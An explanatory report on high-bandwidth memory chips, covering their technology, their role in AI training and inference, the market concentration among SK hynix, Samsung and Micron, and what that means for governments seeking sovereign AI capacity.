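# Sovereign AI and dependence on the three makers of high-bandwidth memory

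## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why does training advanced AI need it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside a processor and exchanges data with it much faster than ordinary memory does. Nearly all accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, have it. Three firms produce it in volume outside China: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

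HBM is also the most expensive component of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM's share of chip component spending by the four leading US accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) rose from around 50% in early 2024 to about 67% by late 2025.

Dependence on the three makers of high-bandwidth memory has become a concern for governments that want sovereign AI, meaning the ability to build and run important AI systems without outsiders' permission. A country can have its own engineers, data centres and power stations and still depend on those firms for memory, which usually arrives already mounted on someone else's accelerator.

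### From a memory cell to a stack

The chips in the stack are DRAM, the working memory of every laptop and phone. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge in a cell's capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller (the circuit that sends the chip its commands) has to refresh every cell many times a second. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 milliseconds as a typical refresh interval for HBM2, an older generation. To read data, the controller opens one row of cells, and a line of amplifiers detects the charges and holds the whole row. The controller then selects the columns it needs, and the data leave through the chip's pins. This works in much the same way in a laptop and an AI data centre, but an ordinary DRAM chip has 4 to 16 data pins, while an HBM stack has a thousand or more.

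Getting that many wires out of a small block of silicon is much of the difficulty. The maker thins each DRAM chip, opens thousands of fine holes through it and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power through the stack. When SK hynix (2024) went from eight layers to twelve, it made each chip 40% thinner to keep the stack the same thickness. Thinner chips warp more easily, and heat escapes less easily from a tall stack. SK hynix deals with both problems by injecting a liquid that hardens around the circuits between the layers.

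The chip at the bottom of the stack, the base die, passes commands and data between the DRAM layers and the processor. For the HBM4 generation, makers are building it with the processes that chip foundries use for processors (*Beyond Host-Side Control*, 2026). Samsung uses a 4-nanometre process for its base die (Samsung, 2026).

An ordinary circuit board cannot carry so many wires so close together. For today's leading accelerators, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC therefore places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only dense, short wiring. This is the main form of advanced packaging, and Epoch AI considers it a separate chokepoint.

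When memory stacks sit beside the processor, their wires have to cross its edge, so the bandwidth depends on the length of that edge, as *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) explains. Each stack takes up part of the edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Once the shoreline is full, a designer cannot simply add more stacks and has to wait for faster ones. That is one reason why the newest generation of HBM matters to accelerator designers, and why adding older stacks is a poor substitute for it.

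### Three generations

A stack's bandwidth is its number of data pins times the speed of each pin, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. HBM3E, the generation used in most accelerators sold in 2025, has 1,024 data pins that run at up to 9.6 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which gives about 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, doubled the pins to 2,048 in the HBM4 standard of April 2025. A stack running at the standard's 8 Gb/s per pin reaches 2 TB/s. Samsung runs its commercial HBM4 faster, at 11.7 Gb/s per pin, and says the maximum is 13 Gb/s.

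| Generation | Data pins | Speed per pin | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,024 | up to 9.6 Gb/s | about 1.2 TB/s | 24 GB (8 chips) or 36 GB (12 chips) | volume production since 2024 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s in the standard, up to 13 from Samsung | 2 to 3.3 TB/s | 24 to 36 GB, 48 GB planned | volume production since February 2026 |
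| HBM4E | 2,048 | 14 to 16 Gb/s | 3.6 to 4.1 TB/s | 48 GB, with 32 and 64 GB planned | samples |

The HBM4E figures come from samples. Samsung shipped its first by the start of June 2026, according to Evertiq's *Samsung Electronics begins shipment of HBM4E samples* (2026), and SK hynix followed later that month (SK hynix, 2026). In October the Czech site Centrum.cz, citing the Korean paper Hankyung, reported that Samsung's version had passed Nvidia's tests, with no contracts, volumes or production date known (*HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie*).

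HBM's top speeds also exceed what accelerators use. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM4 and 19.2 TB/s for its current Rubin GPU. If Rubin has eight stacks, as its predecessor does, each delivers 2.4 TB/s, well below Samsung's maximum.

SK hynix puts twelve 3 GB DRAM chips into a 36 GB stack. Nvidia's B300 accelerator, from the generation before Rubin, carries eight such stacks according to the company, so it has 96 DRAM chips and 288 GB of memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 268 GB of that as usable.

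### What one training step keeps in memory

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts text well.

In each step, the accelerators take a batch of text and pass it through the model's layers in order. At every layer they multiply the incoming numbers by that layer's weights, and they store many of the intermediate results (the activations) for later use. At the end they compare the model's predictions with the words that came next and express the mismatch as one number, the loss. They then go back through the layers from last to first and compute each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages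 for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, to smooth out the noise of single batches.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 bytes of memory per weight during training: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 840 GB before counting activations, almost three times what a B300 holds.

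Training can use fewer than 12 bytes per weight. Engineers can store the optimiser's averages less precisely, and they can discard most activations and recompute them when calculating the gradients, which requires extra arithmetic. *FORGE* (2026) reports measurements on one H200, an older Nvidia accelerator with 141 GB of HBM. A 14-billion-weight model trained by the standard method peaked at 110 GB, or roughly 8 bytes per weight. A 32-billion-weight model fitted, at 134 GB, only with the averages kept in one-byte numbers and the full set of gradients never stored.

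The other option is to move part of the data into the server's ordinary memory, which is several times larger than an accelerator's HBM but far slower. Yuan and colleagues put its speed at about 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s), against 4,800 for the H200's HBM, and the link between the two runs at 128 GB/s or less. *MLP-Offload* (2025) reports that a training step for a 20-billion-weight model took 0.4 seconds with everything in the accelerators' memory, and 3.7 seconds with the optimiser's averages moved to ordinary memory.

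A ninefold slowdown isn't inevitable, though, and *MegaTrain* is the best evidence against treating HBM capacity as a hard limit. Yuan and colleagues keep all the weights, gradients and averages in ordinary memory and send the weights to the accelerator one layer at a time, fetching the next layer while the current one is computing. The server's main processor does the optimiser's work, so the averages never have to move to the accelerator. They trained a model of 120 billion weights this way, using a single H200 and 1.5 TB of ordinary memory.

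But the aim there was to adapt existing models, which takes comparatively little computation, and the paper contrasts this with pre-training at the scale of a trillion weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Yuan and colleagues report a little over 250 trillion operations per second on one accelerator for a model about half that size. At that rate, training Llama 3 70B on a single accelerator would take some 800 years.

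### Why a fast processor waits

An accelerator can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached it. As a first approximation, the time for a piece of work is either the computing time or the time to move the data, whichever is longer. *MLSYSIM* (2026) writes this as T = max(T_compute, T_memory). Patel and Singh use an equivalent formula, the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the processor's peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations performed per byte fetched. The two limits meet where I equals P divided by B. When I is lower than that, the processor sits idle part of the time, and making it faster would not speed up the work.

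NVIDIA rates the B300 at 5 petaFLOPS (5,000 trillion operations per second) on one-byte numbers and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. At those rates, the B300 must perform an average of 625 operations on each byte it reads from HBM to use its full arithmetic capacity.

Some of the work in training easily exceeds that threshold. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations but moves only about 3n² numbers. With one-byte numbers, that is 2n/3 operations per byte, which reaches the threshold at around n = 940. The matrices in large models are bigger than that. Patel and Singh therefore class processing a whole prompt at once as limited by arithmetic, and the forward pass of training is the same sort of work.

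The optimiser's update is at the other extreme. For each weight, it reads 12 bytes, does roughly a dozen operations and writes back about 10 bytes. That is around half an operation per byte, so memory bandwidth alone limits its speed. The other phases also move data to and from HBM almost constantly, because the processor's on-chip memory holds only about 50 to 110 megabytes, a tiny part of any large model.

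Bandwidth does limit training, but less than vendors' talk of a memory bottleneck might suggest. The limit is getting tighter because arithmetic speed is growing faster than bandwidth. By Nvidia's own figures, its H100, a generation older than the B300, must do about 600 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its processor fully busy. Rubin, at 17.5 petaFLOPS for training and 19.2 TB/s, must do over 900. Between those two chips bandwidth grew almost sixfold and arithmetic almost ninefold, so designers will take all the bandwidth that memory makers can offer. In JEDEC's announcement of HBM4, Google vice-president Nikhil Jayaram said that the company needs the step up for both training and inference systems.

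Moving data also uses electricity. Olgun and colleagues found that the HBM on three H200 accelerators drew up to 248 watts on average, about 35% of each accelerator's power budget.

Llama 3 70B's weights, gradients and averages take up 840 GB, which would fit in four B300s. But a single B300 would need 40 years to do the arithmetic at its full one-byte speed, which no real run sustains. Finishing in a month at that speed would take about 490 B300s, with some 3,900 HBM stacks. At this scale, the amount of computation determines how many accelerators a developer needs, and each accelerator comes with eight stacks of HBM. Demand for memory therefore rises with the size of training runs even when software gets better at saving space. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

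### Running a finished model

Memory bandwidth limits speed most during inference, the running of a trained model. The model first reads the user's prompt all at once. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to fetch all the weights that the model uses. Each fetched weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. With one-byte weights and a single user, the chip therefore does 2 operations per byte fetched. It needs 625 to reach its peak speed, so it runs at about 0.3% of that peak.

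SK hynix advertised that a GPU with four stacks of its 12-layer HBM3E can read all 70 billion weights of the Llama 3 70B model 35 times a second. The figure is correct, since four stacks deliver about 4.9 TB/s and the weights take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. At that rate, a single user could get at most 35 tokens a second from the GPU, however fast it does arithmetic.

Operators get around part of this by processing many users' requests together, so that the accelerator can use one reading of the weights for all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token, and the accelerator has to reread that cache for every new token. Patel and Singh conclude that bandwidth limits this part of the work however many users share the machine. They calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B needs a 43 GB cache, so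 a little over three such conversations take up as much memory as the model itself. Model designers have found ways to shrink the cache, by about a factor of ten in DeepSeek's models.

### Degrees of sovereign AI

Governments can mean quite different things by sovereign AI. A government may want to run a model that someone else has trained, or adapt such a model to its own language and laws. It may want to train a model from scratch, own the computers used for training, or make the chips inside them. The need for HBM differs considerably among these goals.

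Small models hardly need high-bandwidth memory to run. An openly available model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight, and about 4 GB after compression to 4 bits, which Patel and Singh describe as possible with minimal loss of accuracy. Ordinary server memory at 200 GB/s can read 4 GB fifty times a second, which is enough for a usable chatbot. It can read the uncompressed Llama 3 70B only 1.4 times a second. That could be enough for a ministry that processes documents overnight, but ordinary memory would be too slow for a public service with millions of users, or for anyone who wants to run the strongest models, which are much larger. The need for high-bandwidth memory also continues after training, because every additional user takes up bandwidth.

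Adapting a model takes little HBM. *MegaTrain* and *FORGE* both did it with a single accelerator, and a university or mid-sized agency can plausibly get a few dozen accelerators. This may be the most useful fact about HBM for a state that mainly wants a good model in its own language.

Frontier training, meaning training at or near the largest scale of the time, needs much more high-bandwidth memory. Even the idealised calculation for a 2024 model came to thousands of stacks, and developers have since moved on to far larger runs.

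A state can train AI without owning a cluster by renting accelerators in a foreign company's data centre. The company then has to obtain the HBM, but the company or its government can end the rental. A state that wants its own machines has to obtain the memory for them. For example, NVIDIA describes a project with the Japanese government and industry, which it calls the world's first national AI infrastructure, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs for AI in robots and other machines. At 288 GB each, the GPUs carry 7.9 million GB of HBM4, equal to 220,000 stacks of 36 GB, or over 2.6 million DRAM chips.

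A state that makes its own accelerators may depend less on Nvidia, but all except a few designs still need HBM. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all designed accelerators to rely less on Nvidia, and The Korea Herald's *As Intel challenges Nvidia, Korean memory-makers tighten HBM pricing power* found in February 2026 that HBM had become a baseline requirement for these designs too. Meta was replacing the ordinary memory on its chip with HBM3E. "You can diversify processors, but you can't diversify away from HBM," an unnamed industry source told the paper. Outside China, a state that needs HBM has to buy it from the same three firms that supply Nvidia.

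## Why do only three companies make it?

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron were already the three largest makers of ordinary DRAM when demand for AI chips took off. By then, decades of price slumps had driven most of their competitors out of the business. A new HBM maker would have to spend years and very large sums catching up with them in DRAM and then learning to stack it before making its first sale.

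### Market shares and the concentration index

The market research firm Counterpoint Research put SK hynix's share of HBM revenue at 58% in the first quarter of 2026, with Samsung and Micron at 21% each, according to *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical* (Moon, 2026). In the second quarter, after Samsung had begun shipping HBM4, Counterpoint put SK hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung's share had been 15% a year earlier.

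The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had passed SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. It based this on Korean export statistics, using exports from the province where Samsung packages its HBM to estimate Samsung's sales, and exports from the provinces where SK hynix has its plants to estimate SK hynix's (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

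There is reason to doubt that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter. Bernstein has Samsung's revenue growing by 33% over the quarter and SK hynix's by 11%, which implies that the two were nearly level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK hynix far ahead. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's second-quarter shares, and assuming Micron's revenue stayed flat, still puts SK hynix ahead in the third quarter by about 47% to 37%. That would fit Samsung's statement to investors, reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*, that its HBM share appeared to have caught up with its share of all DRAM. Counterpoint put Samsung's share of all DRAM at 38%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

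The bank UBS projects that Samsung will overtake SK hynix in 2027, shipping 41% of all HBM, measured in bits, compared with 39% for SK hynix and 20% for Micron, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race*.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many small sellers scores close to zero. The shares for the first quarter of 2026 give:

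58² + 21² + 21² = 3,364 + 441 + 441 = 4,246

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.4. The second-quarter shares give an index of 3,913. Even an equal split among the three makers would give 3,333. US merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so HBM will stay far above that threshold until a fourth maker wins a substantial share.

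Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the same index for many steps in the AI supply chain. HBM scores 4,174, slightly below the figure above because Akimitsu used Counterpoint's shares for 2025. HBM is more concentrated than cloud computing (1,410) and chip design software (2,030), but much less concentrated than advanced packaging (8,100), where TSMC does about 90% of the work, and the machines that print the most advanced chips (about 10,000), which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

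A high concentration index doesn't prove that sellers have market power, the ability to keep prices high without losing customers to rivals. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market may become concentrated just because efficient firms win customers. Akimitsu answers that accelerator designers have few or no substitutes for HBM, so a high index does reflect a real bottleneck. That seems right for buyers, but the three makers also compete with one another. Samsung could hardly have doubled its share within a year otherwise. How much power the three have depends largely on whether other firms can enter the market.

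### How DRAM came down to three large makers

Entering the memory business was once cheap. Micron's founders, three of whom had left the memory maker Mostek, started the company beneath a dentist's office in Idaho with $300,000 from local businessmen (Fortune, 2026). Their first contract was to help Mostek design a new memory chip.

Mostek, then one of the leading DRAM makers, collapsed in the slump of 1985. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip, left the business the same year. DRAM chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. A factory is far more expensive to build than to run, and its owner will keep it running in a glut as long as the price covers the running costs. Prices can therefore stay below the full cost of production for a long time, until the firms with the least money leave the market.

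Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. Hyundai absorbed LG's chip business in 1999, and the merged company, later called Hynix, spent about a decade under its creditors' control before SK Group bought it in 2012. The German memory maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009. In Japan, NEC and Hitachi had combined their DRAM businesses into Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the next year, gaining a factory in Hiroshima that is now one of its main sites for advanced DRAM.

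The survivors have also broken the law to avoid competing on price. Between about 1998 and 2002, DRAM makers secretly coordinated the prices they charged large computer manufacturers. In the United States, Samsung pleaded guilty and was fined $300 million, while Hynix paid $185 million, Infineon (Qimonda's former parent) $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Micron also took part but avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million but spared Micron, which was the first to report the cartel.

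All three of today's HBM makers belonged to a price cartel when the industry had around ten significant firms, and coordination is easier among three. That history is a reason for competition authorities to watch the industry, but it is not evidence of a cartel now, and the growth of AI demand is enough to explain a shortage. Three firms can also hold back new capacity without any agreement, if each sees that the others are cautious about expanding.

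### What a fourth maker would need

A new HBM maker would first need DRAM good enough to stack. In the third quarter of 2026, the three makers had 88% of all DRAM revenue and the Chinese maker CXMT had 9%, according to Counterpoint, leaving about 3% for everyone else. An HBM layer is also a different chip from ordinary DRAM. Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni explained the difference at the Hot Chips conference in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, or blocks of cells that can work in parallel, compared with 32 on a chip of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers. The banks need wiring and power, and the through-silicon vias also take up space.

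Experienced makers struggle with this too. Samsung built its HBM4 from a newer generation of DRAM than its two rivals used, which helped with speed and power use. But yield, the share of chips that work, starts low in any new process, and 박 reports that Samsung had to raise it quickly to produce HBM4 in volume.

Stacking then multiplies small errors. If a maker bonds each of twelve layers correctly 99% of the time, and one bad layer ruins the stack, 0.99¹², or 89%, of its stacks are good. At 95% per layer, only 54% are good, and the maker has to throw away nearly half its stacks along with the good chips inside them. The three makers have had more than one generation of HBM to reduce such losses. SK hynix said on its October results call that its HBM4 yields were above plan and that it had raised its target, as 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, reported.

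Taller stacks will be even harder to make. Sreeramaneni saw a good path to 16 layers but a lot of work beyond that. Heat is part of the problem, because the base die runs hottest and is farthest from the heatsink. SK hynix told the same conference that a height limit of 775 microns would restrict stacking until makers adopt hybrid bonding, which joins the chips' copper contacts directly, without solder. It doesn't expect them to do so before HBM5.

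The finished stack has to pass qualification, the tests an accelerator designer requires before using a memory product. Designers have good reason to be strict, because memory failures can interrupt long runs. Tom's Hardware cites Meta's paper on Llama 3, which describes a 54-day run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Meta attributed 17.2% of the unexpected interruptions to HBM, the second most common cause after failed GPUs.

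SK hynix, the market leader, had trouble with these tests in 2026. The research firm TrendForce said in June that a problem with the timing of HBM4's data signals had delayed customer approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said all three makers had qualified for its Rubin platform by June. A newcomer would face the same tests for every new generation, and would start without a record of earlier products.

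A factory is also expensive to build. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, puts the cost at 150 to 200 trillion won, or roughly $106 billion to $141 billion, with the money tied up for years, according to The Korea Herald's *Kim urges Samsung, SK hynix to reinvest as China narrows technology gap*. Kim was arguing against calls to redistribute the chipmakers' profits, so he had a reason to stress the expense, and he was talking about very large plants. SK hynix's first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, could eventually process 350,000 wafers a month, about the same as Micron's entire current DRAM output of 300,000 to 400,000, according to estimates by Kim Hyung-joon, head of a Korean semiconductor research foundation, in The Tribune. An entrant could start smaller, but its cost per chip would probably be higher.

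The three makers can pay such sums more easily than anyone else. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about six months' profit would pay for a factory at the price the minister gave. A new entrant would have to raise the money from investors or a government before it had any sales.

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, estimates that bringing new manufacturing capacity online takes at least two years. A newcomer would need longer, because it would still have to raise its yields and pass qualification after the factory opened. The product would also change in the meantime. The first samples of HBM4E came little more than a year after the HBM4 standard. A company that started building a factory today would have to design for a generation that accelerator designers have not yet specified.

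High profits are nevertheless attracting interest. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, told reporters in July that memory prices were "abnormal" and would bring in competitors if they lasted. He named Elon Musk's plans to make chips as an early sign. Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building a chip plant called Terafab, and the analyst Son In-jun expects equipment to start arriving in early 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. Son doubts that Tesla can make both processors and memory by itself and thinks working with an established chipmaker is more realistic.

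### HBM and ordinary DRAM share the same wafers

The three makers can increase HBM output without building a factory by using wafers that would otherwise go to ordinary DRAM. Micron's Sreeramaneni said that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, and that the ratio is rising with each generation. CEPA puts the ratio at two. Micron's figure is the better one to use because it is more recent and comes from a manufacturer. At that ratio, each gigabyte of HBM uses wafer area that could have produced about three gigabytes of DDR5.

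UBS estimates that SK hynix will have capacity for 230,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, more than 40% of the 550,000 DRAM wafers that Kim Hyung-joon estimates the company can process. This has severely affected other memory buyers. Tom's Hardware found that 32 GB of DDR5 for a PC cost about $392 in August, up from $110 to $140 a year before. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that phone and car makers are also short of memory.

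Rising prices for ordinary DRAM discourage the makers from shifting so many wafers to HBM that ordinary DRAM runs out. They had set most 2026 HBM prices in annual contracts the year before, while contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. 서 reports in *삼성 100조 이익의 비밀…D램·낸드 '초고마진', HBM값도 뛴다* that TrendForce found server DDR5 was already bringing in more revenue and profit per wafer than HBM in the first quarter.

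TrendForce puts the average price of HBM in 2026 at $1.74 per gigabit. Counterpoint's average for all DRAM in the third quarter was $1.90, according to 조's *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*. The two firms measure somewhat different things, but HBM has clearly lost most of the fivefold price premium that Tom's Hardware reported in August. HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, so at equal prices per bit, a wafer of HBM brings in about a third as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

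The makers have responded mainly by raising HBM prices. TrendForce expects the average to reach $3.84 per gigabit in 2027, partly because more of the HBM sold will be HBM4 and HBM4E. The makers also sometimes move wafers back to other kinds of DRAM. According to TrendForce, SK hynix switched some capacity to server and low-power DRAM when its HBM4 was late. A country that wants accelerators is therefore competing for wafers with buyers of servers, laptops and phones, and a shortage unrelated to accelerators can make HBM scarcer or more expensive.

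SK hynix's operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter, but much of the profit came from a general shortage of DRAM, so the margin is not clear evidence of market power. HBM revenue across the industry only about doubled over the year, while revenue from DDR memory rose by 500%. Total DRAM output grew by only about 4% in bits.

### Where the plants are and when new ones open

SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM mostly in South Korea. Micron is American, but according to CSIS, Micron makes less than 2% of its memory chips in the United States. Its most advanced DRAM comes from Taiwan and Japan. Micron told investors in September 2025 it had installed its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in Japan, to make the same generation of DRAM it was already producing in Taiwan. Two months later, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Micron would build an additional HBM plant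 in Hiroshima.

| Site | Maker | What it adds | Expected timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheongju M15X, South Korea | SK hynix | DRAM for HBM | full capacity by the end of 2026 | 권 and 박 |
| Yongin, South Korea, first factory | SK hynix | DRAM | first clean room in February 2027 | Moon |
| Pyeongtaek P5, South Korea | Samsung | memory | production from 2028 | CEPA |
| Idaho, first factory | Micron | DRAM | first wafers in 2027 | Micron |
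| Idaho, second factory | Micron | DRAM | 2028 or later | Micron |
| Hiroshima, Japan | Micron | HBM | shipments from about 2028 | Nikkei |
| Indiana | SK hynix | HBM packaging | 2028 | SK hynix's 2024 announcement |

After a clean room, the dust-free hall where a factory makes its chips, opens, the maker still needs many months to install machines and raise output, so Yongin will add little in 2027. Chey said that no company has meaningful new capacity coming online that year, although customers have asked SK hynix for 60 to 100% more AI memory than in 2026. UBS expects SK hynix's HBM capacity to grow by only about 17% in 2027, to 270,000 wafers a month. Better yields and denser chips will raise output further, but hardly enough to meet that demand.

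The Indiana plant will stack and package DRAM chips made elsewhere, so the United States will be able to finish HBM there but will still depend on Korean factories for the layers. Micron's two Idaho factories, by contrast, will make the DRAM itself. CSIS expects federal support for such plants to help raise the US share of Micron's output to 10% over the next decade. Most of the company's production would still be in Asia.

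### The risk of a glut

If all the planned factories open, the shortage could turn into a surplus. SK hynix plans four at Yongin, and Samsung plans six at a separate site there. Kim Hyung-joon thinks the new plants could raise output severalfold, and he expects oversupply and falling prices if AI demand doesn't keep pace. He estimates the present shortage at 30 to 40%, whereas in the past an imbalance of around 2% was enough to move prices sharply.

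Investors were already worried in November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reported that the two companies' shares had fallen to about half their peaks. SemiAnalysis had just cut its forecast of HBM demand in 2028 by about 30%, and its forecast of that year's spending on AI accelerators from $1.054 trillion to $758 billion. It still expected spending to grow 21% from 2027 to 2028, but more slowly than it had previously forecast. Jung Woo-sung, an analyst at LS Securities, thought oversupply unlikely in the near term because orders far exceed supply. His argument is convincing for 2027 but less so for 2029, when several of the new factories could be running at once.

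The makers are also preparing to limit their expansion. SK hynix told investors that it would construct new buildings early but open the clean rooms in phases and install equipment as demand requires. Long-term agreements with customers, some with deposits, protect it further. Each maker can sensibly do this by itself, so they can delay a glut in a way that the crowded industry of the 1990s could not.

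A glut would make HBM cheaper and easier for a country to obtain, but it would be a bad time to start making it. A new firm, or a government paying for one, would have to sell its first stacks at falling prices while competing with three companies that had saved up years of record profits.

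## Who gets the memory, and where does a national AI programme stand in the queue?

SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Some customers will therefore go short, and the makers largely decide which ones. Governments rarely take part in negotiations over supply because they almost never buy HBM itself, but buy or rent finished computers that contain it.

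### Who buys HBM

A memory maker sells its stacks to an accelerator designer or to a company that manages production for the designer. According to Epoch AI, Google works with Broadcom for this, and Amazon with Marvell and Alchip. TSMC then mounts the stacks beside the processor. Epoch AI assumes this happens about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships, though it may be as much as 16. A server manufacturer installs the accelerators in servers, and a cloud company, an AI developer or a government buys the servers.

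Packaging cannot start without the HBM, so Nvidia buys it early and keeps a stock. In January 2026 it held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to its data-centre accelerators, and assumes that most of the raw materials for those are HBM. On those assumptions, Nvidia's HBM stock was worth up to $3 billion, about as much as all HBM makers sold in an average month of 2025.

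A national programme therefore depends on two decisions. The memory makers decide how much HBM Nvidia gets, and Nvidia decides which customers get accelerators. A government is at best a party to the second. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners are American.

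The exception is a country whose own firms design accelerators. Those firms have to negotiate for HBM themselves, usually with far smaller orders than Nvidia's.

### The share that four designers take

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value. No company publishes such a figure, so Epoch AI divided its estimate of the four companies' use by a separate estimate of total supply.

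It based its supply estimate on Micron's statements that the HBM market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split those totals into quarters, it divided the HBM revenue of SK hynix or Micron by Counterpoint's estimate of that company's market share.

To estimate the designers' HBM use, Epoch AI first estimated how many accelerators of each type they had made, mostly by dividing revenue by an estimated selling price. It multiplied these counts by the gigabytes of HBM in each type and the price per gigabyte, then added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It also moved each purchase back by about eight weeks, to when the memory went into the package. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so it ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from a plausible range for each, and reported the median.

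The method infers the number of accelerators from revenue and takes the market total from a company that sells HBM. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used more HBM than the world had made in about 5% of the runs for 2025. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but an error large enough to change the overall conclusion seems unlikely.

Nvidia's share of HBM supply alone rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Buyers outside the four American designers still accounted for about 38% in the last quarter of 2024, while Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of US export controls. In 2025 less than 10% was left for everyone else, including Microsoft, Meta and any national chip project. A state that wants to avoid the four designers has very little HBM to compete for.

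### How the makers share out a year's output

SK hynix has sold all its HBM every year since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025). It settles most volumes and prices in the year before delivery. By the end of October 2025 it had finished talks with key customers about 2026, as TrendForce (2025) reported.

Talks for the next round, covering 2027, started earlier, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook*. People in the industry told the Taiwanese publication DIGITIMES that July and August were the deciding months for memory of all kinds, according to Sing Tao Headline's *三大DRAM厂2027年产能传售罄* (2026). By their account, each maker decides internally how much a buyer will get, then informs the buyer and asks for a deposit. Buyers usually get 60 to 70% of what they ask for. Some did not know the round was under way, and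 those who did kept quiet for fear that more buyers would mean less for each. A government that buys through public tenders could easily hear of such a round only after it had closed.

The DIGITIMES figure of 60 to 70% seems to conflict with SK hynix's statement that requests are more than twice its supply, which would mean meeting less than half of them. Part of the difference is that SK hynix was asked about HBM, while the DIGITIMES figure also covers other memory. Requests are also a poor measure of need, because a buyer who expects to get two-thirds of an order has reason to ask for more. Some requests are too large for any maker to plan on filling in full. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK hynix for memory for its Stargate data centres, and SK hynix said the request came to more than twice the world's HBM production capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's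 memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

SK hynix says it does not take such figures at face value. When it plans investment, it also checks customers' finances, their ability to raise money and whether the rest of their supply chain is ready. A rich government would do well on the first two checks, but might do worse on the third if it had no site with enough power or no accelerator designer to use the memory.

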